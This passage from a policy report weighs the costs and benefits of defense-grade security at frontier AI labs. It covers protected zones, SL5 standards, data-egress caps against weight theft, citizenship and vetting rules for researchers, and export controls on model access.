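A lab could apply the strict rules to only part of its business. It would keep training runs, unreleased weights and research code inside a protected zone, with vetted staff, isolated networks and no direct customer access. A finished model would leave the zone only after the lab had reviewed what someone could gain by stealing or copying it. The lab would sell access outside the zone under ordinary commercial security, while hiding its models' reasoning and monitoring heavy users.

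A lab doesn't have to release its best model. It could distill a smaller model from it and sell that, which would keep the strongest weights off public-facing machines. It could also offer the best model to a short list of approved customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as its most capable model to date.

A lab that kept a model inside a secure perimeter would be under pressure to release it from the start, because an unreleased model earns little or nothing. If a competitor releases its best model, the lab will want to do the same, and the perimeter will then protect each model for only the few months before its release. A government could require a longer delay, but it would have to impose it on every lab it could reach, and labs beyond its reach would gain customers.

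Training also depends on the outside world, because models learn to use web search and programming tools and labs buy data from specialized suppliers. Toner told the Senate that in early April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies several leading American labs. The lab could bring in data through a one-way link and build imitation websites for its models to practice on, but suppliers would still hold copies of the data they sold. Contractors with some inside access are another weak point, as the misuse of the key to Mythos Preview showed.

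A barrier between the staff who build a model and those who adapt it for customers would block files more easily than ideas, because the second group needs to know a good deal about how the model was built. Someone who stole the weights of a company's smaller model might also learn much about the design of its larger one.

Labs also use their unreleased models for their own work, including research on the next model. If a lab let only the vetted researchers inside the protected zone use its best model, everyone else at the company would have to work with a weaker one. If it let all its engineers use the best model and connected it to their code, documents and messages, the protected zone would soon include most of the company.

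## What defense-grade security would cost in money and speed

Securing a lab's newest models to defense standards would require spending on buildings, guards and inspections, and would slow the people who work on those models. The expense looks small next to what labs spend on computing, but the delay could matter a great deal. Estimates of the delay are rough because no lab has done its main research under such rules.

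### Buildings, inspections and chips

CMMC Level 3, the top tier of the Pentagon's security rules for contractors, is at the low end of defense-grade security, and RAND places it only at SL3. When the Pentagon proposed the current rules, it estimated that the engineering for Level 3 would cost a large company $21.1 million once and $4.1 million a year, DefenseScoop reported. A small company would spend $2.7 million and then $490,000 a year. Inspections would cost a large company just over $41,000, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Releases Cost Projections for CMMC 2.0 Implementation*. These figures cover only what Level 3 adds to Level 2, so a lab starting from nothing would pay more. Still, at its latest reported pace, Anthropic's revenue would cover the large company's first-year bill in under four hours.

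Secure rooms for classified work, known as SCIFs, cost more to build than ordinary offices. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) estimates about $500 per square foot for large SCIFs and says small or complex ones often exceed $1,000, partly because only US citizens may work on the construction. At $500 to $1,000 per square foot and 150 square feet per person, space for 1,000 researchers would cost $75 million to $150 million, though the lab would have spent some of that on ordinary offices anyway. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the price of a plain office building and adjusts it for construction features and security labor.

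Security could add billions of dollars to the cost of a data center. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost "tens of billions," but that figure doesn't separate security from the expense of building any large data center. If security added 10 percent to the cost of a $50 billion site, it would add $5 billion. That is more than it costs to train a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts frontier training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars this year and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. But $5 billion is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that builders save money by planning for security from the outset.

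Some of the necessary hardware isn't for sale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force drafted in March 2026, calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or opens the case. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of that protection, and chipmakers don't promise that their commercial products will withstand physical attack.

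### Where the research time would go

The draft standard gives the clearest picture of working life at SL5. Researchers would use a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" would hold the protected models. Nobody could write and run code there on the spot, because every program would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. The secure areas would have no wireless devices or cameras, and nobody could be in them alone.

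How much these checks slow research depends on how long an experiment takes without them. If a researcher needs five days to get from an idea to a result, and testing and signing add a sixth, the researcher finishes 17 percent fewer experiments a year. An AI agent that needs five hours and waits another four for a human reviewer finishes 44 percent fewer. The same rule therefore slows research more as AI does more of the work. The task force would let agents run experiments on confined machines outside the enclaves, without full human review.

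Vetting also takes time. A standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If a 200-person team hires 40 people a year and each waits six months for approval, the team loses 20 person-years of work annually, a tenth of its capacity. Some foreign researchers might never get approval. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a faster alternative: checking for risks such as ties to foreign intelligence without issuing a formal clearance.

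Thiergart thinks strict compartments would reduce productivity too much and doubts that engineers would move to the desert to work beside their data centers. The draft would instead let them stay in cities such as San Francisco, working in secure offices with encrypted links to distant sites.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that critics exaggerate the burden, because SL5 would not put a whole lab in a SCIF. Most of a lab's work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Suppose the strict rules cut the output of the people under them by 30 percent, and ordinary precautions cut everyone else's by 5 percent. If a tenth of the staff are under the strict rules, the lab loses 7.5 percent of its output, compared with 30 percent if everyone is. But limiting the strict rules to that tenth would protect only the weights. Protecting the training methods too would mean extending the rules to the many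 more people who know them.

Small labs would suffer most. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) reports one person's worry that a 30-person lab might have to stop all research and put everyone on security. Painter is policy director at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Security also interrupts computing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that monitoring tools made for ordinary companies may not keep up with the flow of data in an AI data center. It adds that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intruder. A lab that pays $50 billion a year for computing would waste about $137 million by shutting everything down for a day.

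Anthropic has shown that a leading lab can accept a substantial delay. It postponed the start of training on its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 put the delay at six weeks or more in *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Anthropic chose this delay itself, and a single pause is easier to bear than a permanent slowdown.

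### Which controls are cheap for what they give

The ratings below are rough judgments, apart from the price of secure rooms.

| Control | Money | Research time | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Low | Low for text, high for training across several sites | Slows the theft of weights even if nobody notices it |
| Fewer copies of the weights, and fewer people who can read them | Low | Moderate, for a small group | Leaves hackers and spies fewer targets |
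| Two-person approval | Reviewers' salaries | Hours or days per request | Forces a disloyal employee to find a partner |
| Secure rooms | $75 million to $150 million per 1,000 people | Moderate | Makes eavesdropping much harder |
| Isolated network | Possibly billions | High | Closes the usual routes for remote hacking |
| Divided knowledge | Low | Probably the highest | Limits what one person can reveal about training methods |

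The National Security Agency adopted two-person approval for sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden leaked its files. This rule provides good security for little money if it covers only the weights, but extending it to all code would slow everyone down. Of the measures in the table, the cap on outgoing data provides the most security for its cost, because it still works after other defenses have failed.

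### How long a thief would need

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such a cap: if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief can't have taken more than that. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses 2 terabytes as the size of a frontier model's weights. A thief can shrink the file before sending it, so the last column assumes a tenfold reduction for illustration.

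| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time if the thief shrinks the file tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would block legitimate traffic and probably raise an alarm. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid notice would need ten times as long.

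A lab that has less text to send can set a lower cap on outbound data. An enclave that serves only 1,000 researchers can operate on about 200 kilobytes a second, so a thief would need 116 days to send out 2 terabytes of model weights. A data center that serves a million customers at once needs a thousand times as much, which would let a thief send out the weights in under three hours. A cap on a whole site therefore protects an internal model far better than a model sold to customers.

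Labs can send less data without sending fewer answers. Text compresses better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its text to a quarter of its size can cut its cap on outgoing data to a quarter, and stealing the weights would then take four times as long. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a design in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. Under the SL5 draft, a lab could remove a model's written reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

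*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that they work only if they cover every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also blocking any message from leaving a server unless it answers an incoming request. Neither measure would stop someone from carrying out a hard drive. Nor would either protect training methods, because Dean measures a month's most valuable secrets in kilobytes, and a kilobyte takes only a thousandth of a second to upload at a megabyte per second.

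The cap could also hinder a lab that trains one model across several data centers, because the sites must exchange huge amounts of data. The SL5 draft keeps each enclave inside a single facility and requires couriers with encrypted drives for any transfer that exceeds the cap. It says this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and mentions a daily exchange of drives as one speculative workaround.

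### Whether the delay would hand the race to China

The usual objection to strict security is that it would slow American labs while Chinese ones kept going. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner replies that a country is better off developing new methods at 90 percent speed and keeping them than working at full speed and losing everything to spies. That is true of those two extremes, but a lab might lose nothing in a given year without strict security, or still lose something with it.

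For the cases in between, suppose security slows research by 15 percent, so that a lab does 10.2 months' worth of work in a year and loses 1.8 months. Suppose also that the lab is nine months ahead of its Chinese rivals, that a theft would erase this lead, and that security would prevent the theft. If the yearly chance of theft is *p*, security prevents an average loss of 9*p* months a year, which is more than the 1.8-month delay if *p* is above 20 percent.

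More generally, the break-even chance is:

*p* = 12*s* / (*L* × *f* × *e*)

Here *s* is the slowdown, *L* is the lead in months, *f* is the share of the lead that a theft would erase, and *e* is the share of thefts that security would prevent.

| Assumptions | Break-even yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
| 15 percent slowdown, nine-month lead, all of it erased, every theft prevented | 20 percent |
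| Slowdown of 5 percent | 7 percent |
| Slowdown of 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Lead of 18 months | 10 percent |
| Lead of six months | 30 percent |
| Lead of three months | 60 percent |
| Theft erases half the lead | 40 percent |
| Security prevents three thefts in four | 27 percent |
| Six-month lead, half of it erased, three thefts in four prevented | 80 percent |

The objection is strongest when the lead is short. Dean assumed a lead of about six months. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers say China's openly available models are narrowing the gap. With a three-month lead and a 30 percent slowdown, security wouldn't be worth the delay even if theft were certain. With the same lead and a 5 percent slowdown, it would be worth the delay once the yearly chance of theft passed 20 percent. Keeping the strict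 zone small therefore strengthens the case for security as much as having a long lead does.

A 20 percent yearly chance of theft adds up to about 67 percent over five years, which may be too high. Dean reports a strong consensus, in anonymous polls at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. But people who attend such workshops probably worry more than most, and the question covered every American lab, so the chance for any one lab is lower.

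The calculation leaves out several things that favor security. It counts a theft as a single loss, but an intruder who stays in the network can take each new model as it appears, and then the lead never recovers. It assumes that Chinese labs progress independently, although a slower American lab gives them less to copy. It also omits harm unrelated to the lead, such as criminals misusing a stolen model. Thiergart adds the risk of sabotage, which would remain even if China had caught up. A lab attacked just as AI began to automate AI research might never recover its position.

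Other omitted factors weaken the case for security. Rivals can narrow a lead through distillation or leaked methods even if the weights stay safe. Delaying models also delays any benefits they would bring the public. Because the delay accumulates, a company that loses 1.8 months a year would lose a nine-month lead in five years if its rival kept up its own pace.

A month's lead may matter little for years and then a great deal once AI can do most AI research. Ideally, a lab would work quickly until then and tighten security just in time, but it can do that only if it has already built secure facilities.

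### Preparing before the need is certain

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first version of its standard covers only what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff programs. Without a change of course, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

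Estimates of how long the work would take vary. Dean forecast that a top-priority government effort could take a lab from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, while Aschenbrenner expected the infrastructure alone to take many years. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the work was probably about three years late. Written standards are still unfinished. Speakers at NIST's July workshop (2026) were due to present the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centers.

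Preparation shortens the time a lab is exposed to theft. If the yearly chance of theft is 20 percent, a lab that needs three years to build its defenses has a 49 percent chance of a theft before it finishes, compared with 11 percent for a lab that needs six months. Aschenbrenner also argues that a gradual start would disrupt research less than a crash program that the government imposed in a crisis.

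The case for waiting is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to design its defenses years ahead. The cap on outgoing data works only while models are much larger than the text they send out, and Dean expects frontier models to start shrinking once AI speeds up research. The draft protects links between sites with encryption devices from two suppliers, which guards against a flaw in one product but not against a mathematical discovery that breaks a method both use. The NSA has warned about that kind of discovery. Thiergart has asked whether a lab could keep serving a model to customers at SL5. If not, a lab could spend billions on a site that suits only part of its business.

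This argument is much stronger for some parts of the design than for others. Thick walls, guard posts, shielded rooms and a trained vetting staff should still be useful after several generations of models, and a lab can replace encryption devices as methods improve. Chips go out of date quickly, but waiting doesn't help because a new security feature takes years to develop. A lab that first asks for one when it needs SL5 will have to use whatever the chipmaker has already built.

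## What citizenship rules would do to research teams

The rules for classified work reserve access almost entirely for US citizens, so a lab that adopted them in full would have to take many of its researchers off its most sensitive projects. That could slow the lab far more than guarded rooms and extra approvals would.

### Birthplace, citizenship and the right to stay

A "foreign" researcher may be someone born abroad, someone without US citizenship, or someone without US permanent residency (a green card). Security rules treat these people differently. A naturalized American can get a security clearance, but a green card holder normally can't.

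Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"), but permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons. For those who do, the commercial rules are based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. The rules for weapons technology also count every citizenship the person used to hold.

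| A researcher born in China who is now | Security clearance | Commercial export rules | Weapons export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US citizen | Possible, though close relatives in China may count against it | No license needed | No license needed |
| A US permanent resident | No, apart from rare limited authorizations | No license needed | No license needed |
| A Canadian citizen on a US work visa | No, with the same rare exceptions | Counts as Canadian | Counts as both Canadian and Chinese |
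| A Chinese citizen on a US work visa | No, with the same rare exceptions | Needs a license for some technology | Officials normally refuse a license |

A rule that labs hire only citizens would have to come from the government. Federal law forbids most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and most permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models briefly came close to a citizenship rule. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not block only foreign users at short notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)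 calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country.

Two weeks later, a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for approved organizations, including their foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the terms. The restrictions on the other model, Fable 5, lasted until June 30.

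The legal basis was stronger for some employees than for others. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that letting someone query a model "releases" the technology behind it, but its argument does not cover employees who work directly with the weights. Officials had also considered barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the ban out of a June executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

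### How many researchers come from abroad

No frontier lab publishes how many of its researchers are US citizens, so the available figures are all proxies. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That would include an American who earned a degree in London.

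The best-known data come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo published in 2020. It sampled 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31 percent of those working at US institutions had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from India and Europe. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that by 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities. These samples include many professors and students, so the shares at a lab could be quite different.

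Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI startups in 2025, according to an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025). Nine founders were born in India and eight in China.

The government approved 219 people at Anthropic for H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). This is one of the few official numbers about a single lab's staff. It leaves out permanent residents, naturalized citizens and people on other visas, and some of the 219 may have left.

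The figures support the claim that labs rely heavily on people born abroad, probably more from China than from any other country. They don't show how many of those people are now citizens, which matters most under a citizens-only rule.

### A team of 100 under three rules

A hypothetical team has 100 researchers, 38 of them from China, as in the 2022 data. The other numbers here are assumptions. Of the remaining researchers, 35 grew up in the United States and 27 in other countries. Of the 38 from China, 8 are now US citizens, 12 are permanent residents and 18 are on visas. Of the 27 from other countries, 9 are US citizens, 8 are permanent residents and 10 are on visas.

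Suppose also that ten people have jobs that let them copy the weights or switch off the model's safeguards. If the lab vets only those ten and two of them fail, the other 98 keep their access.

The last column applies the earlier comparison of delay and theft. It assumes that each person contributes equally, that nobody replaces those who lose access, and that a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead. A team that loses 48 percent of its output falls about 5.8 months behind schedule each year, so the rule is worth the delay only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 64 percentage points.

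| Rule | Keep access | Lose access | Cut in the yearly chance of theft needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only | 52 | 48, including 30 from China | 64 percentage points |
| Citizens and permanent residents | 72 | 28, including 18 from China | 37 percentage points |
| Individual vetting for the ten most sensitive jobs | 98 | 2 | 3 percentage points |

The citizens-only result depends heavily on how many immigrants have naturalized. If a fifth of the 65 researchers from abroad were citizens, 48 people would keep access, and if three-fifths were, 74 would.

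The citizens-only rule could do less harm than the table suggests. If the excluded researchers stayed and were half as useful on other projects, the rule would have to cut the chance of theft by 32 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is still more than the entire 20 percent risk in the earlier example. A lab could also eventually hire replacements. But an actual clearance requirement would be stricter than the citizens-only rule, because all 52 citizens would have to wait for background checks and some would fail.

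### Whether excluded researchers would leave

The closest American precedent is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022. It was meant to combat economic espionage, but it also pursued university researchers for failing to disclose ties to China. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

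In a 2023 paper in *PNAS*, the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin professors at US universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The most worried professors may have been the most likely to respond, and many people who think about leaving never go. But the researchers also tracked where scientists worked from the addresses on their published papers, and found that moves back to China had been rising.

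Security measures and political tension may discourage newcomers more than they drive out people who have already settled. The economist Britta Glennon and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program. Those who did attend became only 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to choose another English-speaking country.

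Data on AI researchers show a similar pattern. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin authors in the 2019 sample who had worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for American PhDs had stayed, so there was no sign of a mass exodus. With only 100 people in the group, though, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from about 79 to 92 percent.

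The United States is attracting a smaller share of new talent. In 2019, 37 percent of the sampled authors with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions. By 2025, nearly 70 percent of researchers with Chinese degrees at a comparable conference had remained in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The pandemic, scarce flights and much better AI jobs in China contributed to this shift. Visa restrictions and suspicion may have contributed too, but these figures can't separate the causes.

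China has had less success attracting foreigners, despite generous grants and a new visa for scientists. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way.

All this evidence probably understates what a citizens-only rule would do, because the China Initiative frightened many scientists but most kept their jobs. A lab employee who lost access to the main research might also lose their job, and a worker on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. Rahman reports that the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period.

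Researchers have also quit over much less than a citizenship rule. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Yao stayed in the American industry, but if every American lab had to exclude noncitizens, a researcher in that position would have to go abroad or give up frontier work.

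### How much a rival would gain

Losing even one researcher can matter a great deal. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, over suspected communist ties. It kept him in the United States for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile development. The ten AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China include Yang Zhilin, who earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

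But Chinese labs no longer need returnees as much. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, examined the 356 researchers credited on seven major papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, including one from April 2026. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home, but that is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because a sample drawn from DeepSeek papers includes few people who stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for estimating departures because it began with people working in the United States.

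A researcher forced out of an American lab might be valuable to DeepSeek because they know the lab's current methods. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument about federal research grants. An applicant turned down on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, perhaps from a hostile government. Excluding people who already know a lab's secrets could cause the leak that the rule was meant to prevent. A rule for new hires only would carry less of this risk but would leave any existing spies in place.

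In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm." Simon expects broad restrictions to shrink American research capacity and speed up China's efforts to build its own, and argues for openness by default, with targeted safeguards in clearly defined sensitive fields.

### How many spies a citizenship rule would stop

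Supporters of a citizenship rule can point out that insiders are a main route for espionage and can do things that remote hackers can't. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee had attended MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than ten years. The employee also held a green card, so if the allegation is true, a citizens-only rule would have caught this case, but one that admitted permanent residents would not have.

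A foreign state can also pressure people who don't want to spy. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence work, and a researcher with parents in China may find it hard to refuse. Beijing has used relatives this way before. In one case that led to convictions in 2023, people working for China flew a former Chinese official's elderly father to New Jersey to pressure the official to return to China. The same method could work on someone who can copy model weights.

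Naturalization doesn't remove this danger, because a new US citizen's parents may still live abroad. Being born in America doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were both born in America, and both sold secrets to Moscow for years. Both had passed background investigations, so their cases are also evidence against relying on vetting alone.

A better argument for a citizenship rule is that investigators can't easily check the background of someone who has spent their life in China. They can't interview a candidate's neighbors in Wuhan or trust the records of a government that may have sent the person. AI Frontiers suggests that background checks might be impossible to complete for a large fraction of the people a top-secret national AI project would want to hire. But citizenship is a crude substitute for those checks. It would exclude a Canadian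 with no worrying foreign ties and admit a recently naturalized American whose history is as hard to verify as a visa holder's. Years of verifiable history in the United States or an allied country would be a better test for the few most sensitive jobs.

Staffing rules also do nothing to stop outside hackers. If insiders caused half of all thefts and noncitizens were responsible for half of those, a citizens-only rule would prevent at most a quarter of thefts. With a 20 percent yearly chance of theft, the rule would lower the risk by at most five percentage points, far short of the 64 points needed to justify it. Individual vetting would be worth its small cost in the example if it prevented about one theft in seven.

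### Vetting people by what they can reach

Just Security proposes that labs adapt technology control plans, which defense contractors and chipmakers have long used to employ foreigners around export-controlled technology. Such a plan sets out who may see what, and covers physical security, computer security, staff screening, training and self-inspection. Screening would become stricter as a job gave access to more:

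- Most employees would go through checks of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about travel, business ties and regular contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who can move the weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

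The lab would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file.

Limiting the strictest checks to a few people also harms fewer innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that two of a lab's 1,000 employees are spies, and that vetting catches 80 percent of spies but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Vetting the whole staff would flag about 50 innocent people to catch one or two spies. Vetting only the 100 people with the most access would wrongly flag about five. The lab could then miss a spy among the other 900, so their jobs must not offer easy access to the model weights.

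California law hinders this kind of vetting. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the lab must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government do the sensitive part and give the lab only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with personnel vetting among the services that agencies may offer willing AI companies. Government vetting would give labs better information, but anyone rejected might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake, so the process would need an independent appeal.

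Even under this system, some Chinese citizens would lose access to some work. Commercial export rules let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but make no such exception for China. Each license application covers one person, who can't do the controlled work while it is pending. According to Just Security, labs would probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but would not have to bar them from the model altogether.

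Dividing research into compartments could let people keep working without a full background investigation. A researcher might run experiments through an interface that never reveals the weights, or work on one part of a training method without seeing the rest. Like other barriers inside a lab, compartments protect files better than ideas. Researchers who are permanently shut out of the most interesting discussions may also leave, so the lab would have to give them a realistic way to earn more access.

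Faster naturalization would reduce the number of people a citizenship rule excludes. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, one of OpenAI's senior national security staff, urged the government to give foreign AI workers an "accelerated pathway to citizenship," Dwoskin and colleagues report. Immigrants normally have to be permanent residents for five years before they can apply for citizenship, and people born in China or India may wait years to become permanent residents. A 1949 law already lets the government admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents for national security or intelligence reasons, but 100 places are far too few if several labs need them. IFP has proposed a larger program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War.

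Citizenship would give researchers a stronger reason to stay. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who naturalizes would also find it harder to move back. But a faster path to citizenship would help security only if officials vetted applicants as carefully as they would for a sensitive job. Otherwise a patient intelligence service could use that path to get its people past the citizenship rule.

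## Offices, data centers and customers abroad

Defense rules would also restrict a lab's dealings with foreigners outside the United States, where it has offices, rents computers and finds many of its customers. How much of that business could continue depends on whether the rules control only the model's weights or any use of the model.

### Where the labs work and sell

Google DeepMind is based in London, where it was founded in 2010, four years before Google bought it. OpenAI opened its first foreign office there in 2023 and later added offices in Dublin, Tokyo, Singapore and Seoul. Anthropic has offices in London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo and Bengaluru. Many of the jobs abroad are in sales and support, but some are in research.

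Copies of the weights are abroad too, because Amazon runs some of Anthropic's Claude models in Frankfurt and Tokyo. Google sells a version of Gemini that runs on machines in a customer's own building. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build.

Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. The foreign share of its revenue is probably lower, because businesses pay much more than consumers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about half its revenue abroad in 2024. If Anthropic earned the same share abroad, losing every foreign customer would cost it more than $33 billion a year, based on its latest reported annual revenue rate. That is over six times the one-time $5 billion that security might add to the cost of a very large data center.

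### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial technology with military uses, and the State Department licenses exports of arms. Under both sets of rules, a company can export technology by sending a file or showing it on a screen. The deemed-export rule covers sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. A companion rule covers "deemed reexports," as when a researcher in London shows American technology to an Indian colleague in the same office.

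In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department put model weights on its control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Companies based in the United States and 18 close allies got broad exceptions. The rule also limited chip exports by country, and put Portugal in a lower tier than Britain. *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, published by the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, says this needlessly alienated allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

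No general control on model weights seems to have replaced the diffusion rule. The Trump administration has instead promoted American AI abroad, offering financing and priority export licenses to groups of companies that sell chips, data centers and models as a package. In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated any foreigner's use of two models as an export, claiming more power over one company than the diffusion rule had claimed over the whole industry.

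Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things such an order might control. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. A model's dangerous answers might also qualify, since the law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. The case for controlling all access to a model is the weakest. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

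The department could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

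The department withdrew the order on June 30. Its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the license requirement for exports, reexports, deemed exports and deemed reexports. The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the power to impose the requirement.

### One model in three countries

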